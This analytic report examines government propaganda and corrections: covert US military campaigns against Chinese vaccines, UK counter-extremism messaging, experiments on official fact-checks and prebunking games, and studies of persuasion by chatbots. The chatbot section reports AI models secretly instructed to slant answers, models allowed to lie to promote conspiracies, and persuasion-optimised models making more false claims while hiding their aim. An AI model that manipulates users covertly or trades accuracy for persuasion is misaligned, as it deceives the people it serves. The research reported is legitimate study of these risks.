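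A few covert posts did spread, including two Facebook videos from fake Central Asian news outlets that received hundreds of thousands of views. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols. The other showed an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert and had no political content, so its views helped American policy only by drawing attention to the outlet. Followers are also hard to interpret. Among the 13,946 closely connected Twitter users whom the researchers mapped, 2,429 belonged to groups that supported the Iranian government and 2,415 to groups that opposed it. A few of the covert accounts posted hardline Iranian views, which may have attracted some of the government's supporters. Others may have followed an account to argue with it.

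### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

The US military ran a covert campaign in the Philippines to make people distrust Chinese medical aid during the pandemic. *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a Reuters report published by TimesLIVE, describes how soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, impersonated Filipinos on social media. Their posts called Chinese masks and vaccines fake and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". China's Sinovac was the first Covid-19 vaccine available in the Philippines and the main one there for about a year. The military also told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, to put them off the vaccines.

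At least six senior State Department officials had objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. A senior officer involved in the programme told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective." Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020. The White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but some of the deceptive posts continued into that summer.

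The fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts, or whether anyone died after refusing a vaccine because of them. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte threatened to jail those who refused. This evidence does not show that the campaign caused most of that shortfall. Sinovac had arrived only in March, a scare over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary, and a dispute in the South China Sea had made them suspicious of China.

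Doctors feared that the damage would spread beyond one vaccine. Daniel Lucey, an infectious disease specialist at Dartmouth, pointed to Pakistan, where the CIA had used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in its search for Osama bin Laden. When people found out, they turned against an unrelated polio campaign, and some attacked health workers. In the Philippines, doubts about Sinovac could have turned people against the American vaccines that arrived later. The fear is well founded, but it isn't evidence of how many Filipinos reacted that way.

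The Pentagon's review found that commanders had not kept enough control over their contractors, a problem similar to one auditors had found at the Global Engagement Center. It also faulted the main contractor for doing a poor job of hiding the accounts. Commanders must now work with American diplomats in the countries they target. The Pentagon admitted to the Philippine government in a document dated 25 June 2024 that it had spread propaganda against Sinovac, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). It called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities", The Express Tribune reported.

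### Messages through community groups

Britain's Home Office sent messages through real community groups. Its Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) hired the company Breakthrough Media Network to produce films, websites and social media pages meant to keep young British Muslims from joining Islamic State. The unlabelled Help for Syria leaflets were part of this work.

The groups said they kept editorial control, but documents in The Guardian's *Revealed* show that RICU believed it had the final say. According to Statewatch's *UK government 'running covert counter-extremism propaganda campaign'*, some of the charities that fronted campaigns did not know about Breakthrough. A former minister told The Guardian it would be "naive" to think the government could deliver these messages openly. Breakthrough wrote that its audiences would be highly unlikely to believe anything they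 attributed to the state.

That may well have been true, but Frances Webber of the Institute of Race Relations said the groups would lose trust if they disclosed government support, and also if someone else revealed it later. The Home Office replied that it let organisations decide whether to talk publicly about their work with RICU, and that many of those involved were brave people it had to protect. RICU itself stayed obscure. Fifteen years after its founding, it appeared fewer than ten times on the government's website, according to Prevent Watch, a group critical of Prevent, the British counter-radicalisation programme.

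RICU tried to learn whether its messages worked by testing some of them on focus groups and having staff watch online forums afterwards for changes in what people were saying. But the focus groups did not know about the link to Prevent, so their reactions could show how well a message worked while the link was secret, but not how people would feel once they learned who had written it.

### What exposure costs

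A government that hides its role in a message risks losing trust if someone exposes that role. Hiding makes sense only if the message's benefit while its source stays secret is greater than the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss of trust.

The American evidence suggests that *G* was small, since so few people responded to the covert accounts. The chance of exposure was high. Facebook's staff had easily identified the military's fake accounts, and many of the accounts that Graphika and the Stanford researchers studied were detectable because they posted in the first second of a minute. Nobody in these cases measured *L* by surveying the same people before and after exposure, so the damage to trust is still a prediction. It is a reasonable one, because exposure also gives people a reason to doubt a government's honest messages, such as an appeal to get vaccinated.

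AI could change the first two quantities. One fake Central Asian outlet ran literal translations that read unnaturally in Russian, a problem current language models would largely fix. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants, and found that AI helped propagandists work across languages and avoid detection. Accounts that are better written and harder to catch would make secrecy more tempting, but they would not reduce the loss of trust if the secret came out. A government caught running thousands of convincing personas would probably lose more trust than one caught with a few hundred clumsy ones.

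### Why reach is not effect

The government-funded game *Pathways* shows how misleading an audience figure can be. The game teaches secondary school pupils in north-east England about extremism, and one of its characters is Amelia, a purple-haired schoolgirl who complains about migrants and invites classmates to join a secret group. In January 2026 far-right users made Amelia a heroine in AI-generated videos. The Star's *UK schoolgirl game character Amelia co-opted by far-right* (2026), an AFP story, reported that Elon Musk reposted a message from an account in her name and that German and Dutch versions of the character appeared. Ynet's *UK government's 'own goal'* reported that women later dressed as Amelia in purple wigs for an anti-immigration protest in London.

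Visits to the website of Shout Out UK, which made the game, went up, a success by the usual measures of reach. The game's failure online may not extend to the classroom. eWeek's *How an AI Goth Girl Became a Political Meme Machine* reports that the company's founder, Matteo Bergamini, told The Guardian that teachers were supposed to use the game with other materials and that schools still gave good feedback. The pupils and the people sharing the memes were different audiences, so how one responded is weak evidence about the other.

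Even when the right people see a message, its total effect depends on how many of them it persuades. A post that reaches a million people and persuades 0.1% of them changes 1,000 minds, while conversations that reach only 20,000 people but persuade 10% of them change 2,000. A unit that reports only its reach would rank the post far above the conversations.

Likes and shares are no better as a substitute, because fake accounts can produce them. The fact-checkers, journalists and others whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed in Taiwan thought propagandists were trying both to deceive people and to make certain opinions look more common than they were. AI can help with the latter by rewording one message many times so that the copies look like independent posts. A government that compares its own shares with those of a hostile campaign may therefore be comparing shares by real people with shares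 by fake accounts.

Official campaigns rarely have a comparison group of similar people who did not get the message, partly because officials want to reach everybody at risk and partly because people choose what they read. The Home Office defends Prevent by saying the programme has diverted nearly 6,000 people from violent ideologies. That figure does not measure the programme's effect, because without a comparison group the Home Office does not know how many of them would have turned away from violence anyway.

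Leaflets are easier to test, because officials can choose at random which streets get them first, but departures to join Islamic State may be too rare for a test to detect an effect. Suppose that one home in 10,000 would otherwise produce someone who leaves, and that a leaflet prevents a quarter of these departures. Among 760,000 homes with the leaflet, the number Help for Syria covered, there would be about 57 departures, against 76 among the same number of similar homes without it. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the leaflet did nothing, so an experiment covering 1.5 million homes could still miss a worthwhile effect. Researchers could survey attitudes instead, which takes far fewer people, but a young man who tells an interviewer that he opposes Islamic State may be saying what he thinks the government wants to hear.

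## Experiments on corrections that come from governments

In the usual experiment on corrections, researchers recruit people online, show them a false claim, randomly choose some of them to also see a correction, and then ask everyone the same question, such as how accurate the claim seems.

To test whether it matters that a correction comes from a government, researchers show one group an unsigned correction and another group the same correction under an official name. Suppose 40% of people believe a claim if they see no correction, 30% if they see an unsigned one, and 32% if they see one with a ministry's logo. The logo has reduced the correction's effect from ten points to eight. An experiment needs about 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the ten-point effect, but about 8,400 to detect the two-point difference. Few experiments are that large, so an experiment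 that finds no difference between sources has usually ruled out only a large difference.

### Corrections under an official name

Vraga and Bode (2018), in *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media*, varied who replied to a false health post. A single correction from the CDC, the US public health agency, reduced false beliefs, while one from an ordinary user did not. The CDC's correction had the largest effect on people who had believed the claim most strongly, and the agency lost no credibility by posting it. According to Flynn and Li, in *Using expert sources to correct health misinformation in social media*, the CDC's correction was slightly less effective when a user repeated it.

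Vraga (2017), in *Expert organizations can be effective in correcting health misinformation on social media*, advised users to stop replying once a body like the CDC has answered, and advised expert bodies to consider monitoring controversial topics so they can respond immediately. For a government agency, that means watching what citizens post, which is how the British unit got into trouble. The finding behind this advice may also be dated, since the experiment took place before the pandemic made the CDC a partisan issue.

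The most direct test of an official label was an experiment in October 2022 with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Each read a misleading article about climate change or Covid-19 vaccines. Most also read a message countering it, either before the article (a prebunk) or after it (a debunk), and half of these messages carried the European Commission's name. Both kinds made people roughly 4 to 7 percentage points less likely to agree with the false claim, and debunks did slightly better. Naming the Commission did not significantly change people's agreement with the claim, how credible they found the article or their willingness to share it. But with only about 2,000 people seeing each version, named and unnamed, the experiment could have missed a loss of two or three points in the messages' effect.

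Trust in the EU mattered for one outcome. People with little trust found the misleading article more credible after a debunk signed by the Commission than after an unsigned one. Critics of official fact-checking would predict this, but the evidence is thin. In separate analyses of each country, the effect was significant only in Greece, and the researchers measured trust at the end, when the messages might already have changed it.

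Other experiments also find that trust in the messenger matters. Van Erkel and Van Aelst compared fact-checks from independent organisations with fact-checks from public broadcasters in 16 European countries. The fact-checks worked in every country, but who did the fact-checking made a difference, especially in combination with how much people trusted them. *How effective are fact-checks in Pakistan and who engages with them?* found in 2025 that trust affected how well corrections worked there too, though it sampled only 302 people.

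The European result is fairly reassuring for a government deciding whether to sign its messages, because hiding the source would gain it at most a few points on subjects like vaccines and the climate.

### When a correction damages true beliefs

A correction can fail no matter who issues it. Dartmouth's *Lessons Learned From Addressing Myths About Zika and Yellow Fever Outbreaks* (2020) describes three experiments that John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues ran online with Brazilian adults in 2017 and 2018. The experiments used information that public health officials had provided to dispel myths about the two diseases. The Zika corrections did not reduce the false beliefs they targeted, and they often made people's other beliefs about the disease less accurate. This loss of accuracy appeared in both years, so it was probably not due to chance.

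The yellow fever corrections worked better. Scientific American's *Attempts at Debunking “Fake News” about Epidemics Might Do More Harm* suggests that Brazilians may have known that disease better. One explanation for the Zika result is the "tainted truth" effect, in which warning people that some claims about a subject are false makes them doubt the true ones too. Neither set of corrections increased support for policies against the diseases or made people more willing to protect themselves.

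Carey's team did not compare official messages with the same messages from a non-government source, so the experiments cannot show that such a source would have done better. They do show that a health ministry should test its corrections before an epidemic campaign and check whether they weaken beliefs that were already accurate.

### Claims about the government itself

Citizens know that a ministry has a reason to lie when it denies a story about its own minister, whereas a health ministry correcting a myth about mosquitoes has no obvious reason to. Official corrections might therefore work worst in the cases that governments care about most, and on the people who distrust governments most.

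The first experiments on such denials come from China. Huang (2017), in *A War of (Mis)Information*, showed internet users rumours that reflected badly on the government, with or without an official rebuttal. The rumours reduced trust in the government. The rebuttals generally reduced belief in the rumours, but often did not restore trust unless the government produced solid and vivid evidence or won the backing of a public figure whom people saw as independent. Chen and Lu (2024) also found that evidence made official debunks on the Chinese platform Weibo more credible.

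Huang's two 2012 experiments had 631 and 799 participants, nearly four-fifths of them in their twenties. Each group had between 118 and 177 people, too few to detect a modest recovery of trust. Some of the corrections that appeared not to restore trust may therefore have restored a little.

*When "Fake News" Becomes Real* (Wang and Huang, 2021) tested what happens when a government denies a rumour that turns out to be true. One group of Chinese participants read a rumour about car registration policy, a second also read the government's denial, and a third read both and then learned that the rumour was true. The denial persuaded people until they learned it was false, and those who learned this were then less satisfied with the government. According to Big Think's *Study*, the researchers returned to the third group three weeks later with a similar rumour and a new denial, and its members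 were much less likely to believe the denial than newly recruited participants were. The follow-up is weaker evidence than the first survey because participants were not randomly assigned to the returning and new groups.

Other experiments suggest that governments have more room than this to mislead the public. Among 2,236 people in China, falsely positive news about the economy and air pollution raised support for the government. Even after credible sources corrected the news, trust stayed at least as high as in the control group. In American experiments, politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained more support than those who apologised or said nothing, at least when people read about the scandal. Because a self-interested denial can raise support even when it is false, a rise in support after a rebuttal is not evidence that the rebuttal was honest.

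### Election fraud

Claims of election fraud are a good test of government corrections because they accuse the state itself. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested two kinds of message on 3,772 Americans shortly before the 2022 midterm elections and on 2,949 Brazilians in February 2023. The official message explained how election offices protect ballots and voting systems. The American version came from the website of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and the Brazilian version came from the electoral court that had run the disputed election. Both versions opened with a warning about false claims. The other message quoted allies of the losing candidate who accepted the result, such as Republican judges who had rejected Donald Trump's lawsuits. A control group read about unrelated subjects such as hiking.

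| Belief | Control group | Official message | Losing side's allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden rightfully won in 2020 (all Americans) | 71.8% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Biden rightfully won in 2020 (Republicans) | 32.5% | 38.5% | 43.8% |
| Confidence in the 2022 election (all Brazilians) | 56.6% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Confidence in the 2022 election (Bolsonaro's warmest supporters) | 20.0% | 28.2% | 28.5% |

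On this evidence, official messages work even on the people most inclined to doubt the state. In both countries the doubters moved slightly more than the average participant. This is partly because 61% of the Americans had already given the strongest possible answer about Biden's victory and could not move further.

The source still mattered to Republicans. Their own side's judges and officials moved them by 11.3 points, nearly twice as much as the official message did. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, had found much the same when he varied the source of corrections to the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would set up "death panels" to decide who deserved care. In his account for the Scholars Strategy Network, the most effective source was a Republican politician, who had nothing to gain by defending a Democratic president's law. A government can't easily arrange this,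 because an opponent who speaks at its request is no longer speaking against their own interest.

In Brazil, the electoral court's message raised confidence in elections as much as messages from Bolsonaro's allies did, and it reduced belief in fraud more. Carey and colleagues think the court's message worked because it told people something new about how the system protects votes. They also suggest that the results may have differed between the countries because the Brazilian allies had spoken just after the election, and their statements may have been less convincing than two years of American court rulings.

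A third experiment, on 2,030 of the same Americans in January 2023, tested whether the opening warning helped. Among Republicans, 41.3% of the control group believed false statements about election procedures, compared with 24.4% of those who read the official facts with the warning and 19.7% of those who read the facts alone. The warning was that "politically-motivated groups" were trying to mislead voters, and many Republicans may have thought this meant their own side. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, says in the University of Notre Dame's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that such warnings can make people "more skeptical of the message itself" in a polarised setting.

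Confidence in elections hardly changed in this third experiment. In the control group, 86.8% were confident about the 2022 election, compared with 87.1% in the treatment group that saw the warning and 86.8% in the one that didn't. So people can learn that officials test voting machines and still feel the same about the result. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a similar pattern for misinformation, which changes beliefs much more than attitudes.

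In the first experiment, some effects of the official message on beliefs about fraud were still detectable in December, a month or more later, while those of the Republican voices mostly were not. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) also reports lasting change, and relates it to recent findings that people generally move towards the evidence, even on contentious subjects. Older studies had predicted that people would defend their party's version.

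The central worry is about half right. Official facts do correct particular beliefs among people who distrust the state, but they restore trust much less reliably, and the Chinese experiments found the same pattern. None of this work tested a Western government's denial of a story about a minister's misconduct, where officials hold the evidence and nobody else can check it. CISA, whose facts worked on Republicans, has stopped helping states respond to election misinformation.

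### The games

Prebunking games teach manipulation techniques instead of correcting particular claims. The US government supported two. Harmony Square, which CISA and the Global Engagement Center backed, came out in 2020. The player becomes "Chief Disinformation Officer" of a peaceful town and sets its residents against each other through trolling, emotional language, fake accounts and escalating conflict. The game takes about ten minutes. In Cat Park, which the Global Engagement Center supported in 2022, the player joins activists who want to stop a city from building a park for cats, and helps them with misleading headlines, memes and doctored images.

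Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who helped to design Harmony Square at the University of Cambridge, ran an experiment on it with 681 people, some of whom played Tetris instead. Harmony Square players afterwards rated manipulative posts as less reliable, felt more confident in their judgement and were less willing to share such posts. A later experiment by researchers from the same group found that Cat Park also made players rate manipulative posts as less reliable. Because the testers were close to the games' makers, independent tests would be useful.

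The Harmony Square experiment tested players only immediately after the game. Researchers have followed players of Bad News, an earlier game by the same designers, for longer. Its effect lasted at least three months in people who were tested regularly, but faded within about two months in people who weren't. The regular testing probably acted as extra training, which ordinary players don't get.

A more basic objection is that players may learn to distrust everything. Suppose that people believe 60% of true headlines and 40% of false ones before a game, and 45% and 25% afterwards. Belief in false headlines has fallen by 15 points, but so has belief in true ones, so the gap between them, known as discernment, is still 20 points. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on Bad News and Go Viral!, a game about Covid-19. They found that players had mostly become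 more willing to call any headline false, and no better at telling true from false.

In experiments with more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, fact-checks and media literacy tips had the same problem as games: they reduced belief in false claims but also made true information seem less credible. The European Commission experiment could not detect this effect because it showed people only misleading articles. Carey and colleagues did test for it, and their official messages made people better at recognising both true and false statements. Unlike training in suspicion, a factual explanation gives people something to believe as well as something to reject. This is especially important for governments, because a generally suspicious public will also reject their health advice.

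### Whom people say they trust

For its 2025 Digital News Report, the Reuters Institute asked people in 48 countries and territories where they would go to check something online that they suspected was false. About 38% named a news outlet they trusted, 35% an official source such as a government website, and 9% an AI chatbot. In the same survey, 47% considered their country's politicians a major source of false or misleading information. Many people evidently distinguish the government's website from the people who run the government, and a government that fact-checks a political claim is asking them to drop that distinction.

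Americans are divided on whether the government should restrict false information as well as respond to it. In 2018, the Pew Research Center found that 39% of adults wanted the government to restrict false information online, even if that limited freedom of information. The share rose to 55% in 2023 and fell to 51% in 2025. Pew did not ask who would decide what was false, so support for restriction does not show that people trust officials to decide.

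People who trust government tend to believe less misinformation. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a review, cites national surveys showing this for Covid-19 myths in Lebanon, Norway and Spain, but finds the relationship more complicated in the United States, where trust varies by party and agency. A Dutch study, *Trust in institutions and misinformation susceptibility both independently explain vaccine skepticism*, found the same link, though it was small to modest. These are correlations. Distrust may lead people to believe rumours, or rumours may lead them to distrust, so a government can't tell from the surveys whether building trust would protect its citizens.

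### Outside the laboratory

Carey and colleagues kept people on each article for at least ten seconds, asked them a question about it, and made those who got it wrong read it again, up to twice. People reading on their phones can skim or skip an article. The participants were also unusually attentive, and nobody told them during the experiment that the electoral court was lying, whereas in Brazil in 2022 the president was attacking the voting system.

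The effect of a correction can also disappear. In one study, 1,841 people in Britain read a fact-check of a 2017 election claim that EU immigration was hurting the health service. They corrected their beliefs, but the effect was gone when the researchers asked again. A government that wants a correction to last probably has to repeat it.

How people act on a correction is even harder to predict. In early 2020 a rumour spread in Japan that toilet paper would run out. *Impact of correcting misinformation on social disruption* compared tweets with sales data and found that far more people had seen tweets correcting the rumour than tweets spreading it, and that views of the corrections were among the best predictors of sales. The analysis used a statistical model of sales without a control group, so it can't prove that the corrections caused the buying. But it is plausible that they did, because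 a shopper who knows there is plenty of toilet paper may still buy some in case other shoppers believe the rumour and empty the shelves.

A laboratory experiment would have missed this, because researchers would have asked each person whether the rumour was true and counted the correction as a success. The corrections also told many people about a rumour they had never heard. An office takes that risk whenever it broadcasts a rebuttal, but not when it answers a citizen's question about a rumour, because the person asking has already heard it.

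## Experiments on persuasion by conversational AI

A chatbot can find out why someone believes a claim and respond to those reasons, whereas a published correction gives every reader the same explanation. Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments to measure how much difference this makes. In most of them, people rate a belief or policy from 0 to 100, have a short typed conversation with a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate it again. A control group chats about something neutral.

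### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and their evidence for it, in their own words. OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement for the participant to rate. The model, which had been given the participant's evidence, then argued against the theory for three rounds, lasting about eight minutes on average. The researchers told all participants they were talking to an AI.

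In the original figures, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another, a drop of about 20% from the starting level. The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months and found no significant fading. The conversations also worked on entrenched political theories, such as fraud in the 2020 presidential election. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

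The journal Science has since published an expression of concern about the paper. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They maintain a reanalysis supports the findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected files Costello and colleagues posted in September 2026 reduce the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044 and still show a drop of about 20%.

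Later experiments support the result. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method works even when people think the AI is human, so it doesn't depend on special respect for machines. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations reduced their confidence in those claims more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. That statement is similar to a government label calling an article disinformation with little explanation.

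The same technique can spread false beliefs. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. When allowed to lie, the AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterward than those who heard the case against.

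A later correction reversed the false beliefs, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy. An instruction to give only accurate information also sharply weakened the case for the conspiracies. In a government system, officials or their supplier would write that instruction, and citizens would normally not see it.

### Facts in large numbers

The UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities ran the largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 AI models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

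The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values were less persuasive than facts. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

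Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This does not necessarily contradict the conspiracy experiments, because they used a different kind of tailoring. Costello's model answered the evidence people had offered, while much of the data in the British study described who they were, such as their age and party. Any chatbot that reads the other person's messages already does some of what Costello's model did. The studies therefore favour the explanation that people change their minds when they are given many relevant facts in reply to what they have said.

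There is stronger evidence that the number of facts in a message affects persuasion than that their fit to the person does. Researchers have measured the number of facts across many conditions, but comparing a conversation with a leaflet doesn't isolate the effect of fit, because the two also differ in length and in how much attention people pay.

### Why training for persuasion lowers accuracy

Researchers in the British study checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with another AI model whose ratings agreed closely with those of human fact-checkers, and rated 81% as accurate. But the methods that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

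One of the training methods may explain why. The researchers trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. With open models this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The score has no penalty for false statements. Replies with more claims tend to score higher, and once a model has used the facts it can recall reliably, it has to use ones it recalls less reliably or make some up.

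False claims seem to be a by-product of this pressure, because they don't persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without changing persuasion. So a government could probably insist on accuracy without losing much persuasiveness, as long as its chatbot still had enough true things to say.

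A government that asked a supplier only for the most persuasive system would get a much less accurate one. Across all conditions, the average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one per conversation. In the most persuasive conditions, it contained 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or between six and seven per conversation.

Citizens would be unlikely to notice false claims. In a later study by some of the same researchers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied to them (a correlation of 0.05).

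### Chatbots against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or as a sport. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or an AI.

The AI moved opinion on British policy issues by about 13 points. Ordinary members of an online panel moved it by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9 and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, they moved opinion by 9.7 points.

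The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The debaters caught up only when the researchers held the AI to roughly their length and speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. This is good evidence that the AI won because of how much it wrote. A spoken conversation, where both sides talk at the same speed, might therefore be closer.

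In the last experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence, although the fundraisers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

The effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers followed up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs may have lasted longer because Costello's participants had learned that a specific claim was wrong, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about tax or housing.

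### Eight weeks of hints against one open conversation

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some participants' existing views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

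The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one survey question, the campaign's effect was 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the conversation's was 21 points.

In the covert group, the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economic topics. When the topic came up, the assistant typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users in this group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

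The experiment doesn't show that secrecy weakened the arguments, because the covert messages were also shorter, rarer and usually days or weeks old when people answered the final survey. A smaller test by the same team suggests that a hidden slant can persuade people who are already discussing the topic. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had secretly told either to be balanced or to present social media positively. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

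This test may be more relevant to a government than the main one. A tax assistant that slips in praise for a pension reform would probably achieve little and annoy people. But a citizen who asks about the reform itself is willing to listen, so a slanted answer could have a real effect.

### Telling people that the chatbot wants to persuade them

The EU now requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Just before the requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested that kind of disclosure against a fuller one. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy" and instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts without admitting that it was trying to persuade them. Only the notice around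 the chat window differed between participants.

| Disclosure | What participants saw | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 |
| AI identity | An official EU badge, a notice that the chat partner was an AI chatbot, and a banner repeating this throughout the chat | 13.1 |
| AI identity and intent | The same, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, its actual instructions and its orders to hide its aim | 6.3 |

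The AI label made no meaningful difference. Nearly everyone who saw it remembered it, but 98% to 99% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Only the fuller notice, which began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", gave people new information, and it cut the shift in opinion by about half. The estimated reduction varied in size but appeared on all 60 issues.

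About half the shift remained. Participants who saw the fuller notice did not leave the conversation early, and they wrote slightly more messages. They argued back more in their heads, rated the chatbot as more manipulative and felt colder towards it, but they were not significantly angrier. Some of the 6.3 points may not be due to persuasion, because the experiment had no comparison group that chatted about a neutral topic. The evidence for a difference between the notices is stronger, because the researchers assigned them at random.

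Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also see the results as a warning for governments. They expect chatbots to attract governments that want to inform people and build support for policies. But participants who learned of the chatbot's purpose found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. Both differences were about a third of a point on seven-point scales. The researchers suggest that some of this disapproval could spread to the cause and its backers.

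The penalty may not be the same size for a government that is open about trying to persuade. People learned from the notice that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its aim, so we can't tell how much of their disapproval was about the concealment rather than the attempt to persuade. A health ministry whose chatbot opened with "I'd like to convince you to get vaccinated" would have no hidden aim to reveal. But lost goodwill could do a ministry more harm than a campaign, which can disband after a vote, because the ministry still has to run its other services.

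### No study names the government as sender

None of these experiments told participants that a government was speaking to them. Participants in Costello's study knew only that they were talking to an AI, those in Velez's used a research team's assistant, and those in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's heard from an unnamed campaign. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but its chatbots did not speak in the government's name.

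It is therefore uncertain how much a government signature would weaken a chatbot's messages. A European Commission signature made written corrections less effective by a few points at most, and the loss for a chatbot might be just as small. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that their AI worked better on people with more trust in institutions, even though no institution had signed its messages. An official logo could widen that gap, which matters because the people a government most wants to reach are often the ones who trust it least.

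The name could also change how people behave in the conversation. The method depends on people explaining why they believe something, and someone who suspects that officials keep a record may give a false reason or none. Many would never start the conversation, and a survey experiment that pays people to take part can't count them. No study shows how people react when an official chatbot defends the government's own conduct, where the government has an obvious interest in the answer.

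Researchers could settle some of this fairly cheaply by varying the name on the chatbot, as they have done with written corrections. If answers varied as much as in the disclosure experiment, about 1,500 people per group would be enough to detect a two-point difference. Measuring who refuses to talk would require a field test in which a government invites a random sample of citizens to use the chatbot, then surveys all of them, including those who ignored the invitation.

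### From the laboratory to a country

Large effects in these experiments can become tiny in a whole population. Suppose a government's chatbot reaches 2% of citizens, shifts support for a policy by 10 points among them, and 30% of that shift lasts. The last two figures are close to those that Lin, in *Governing AI Persuasion*, gives for experiments on voters, where a short conversation moved preferences by about 10 points and about 30% of the effect remained after a month. The overall change is

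share reached × shift × share lasting = 0.02 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.06 points.

In a country of 50 million adults, a change of 0.06 percentage points is 30,000 people. The government would have to survey about 11 million people in each of two national polls to distinguish a change that small from chance.

| Scenario | Reached | Shift | Lasting | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 10 points | 30% | 0.06 points |
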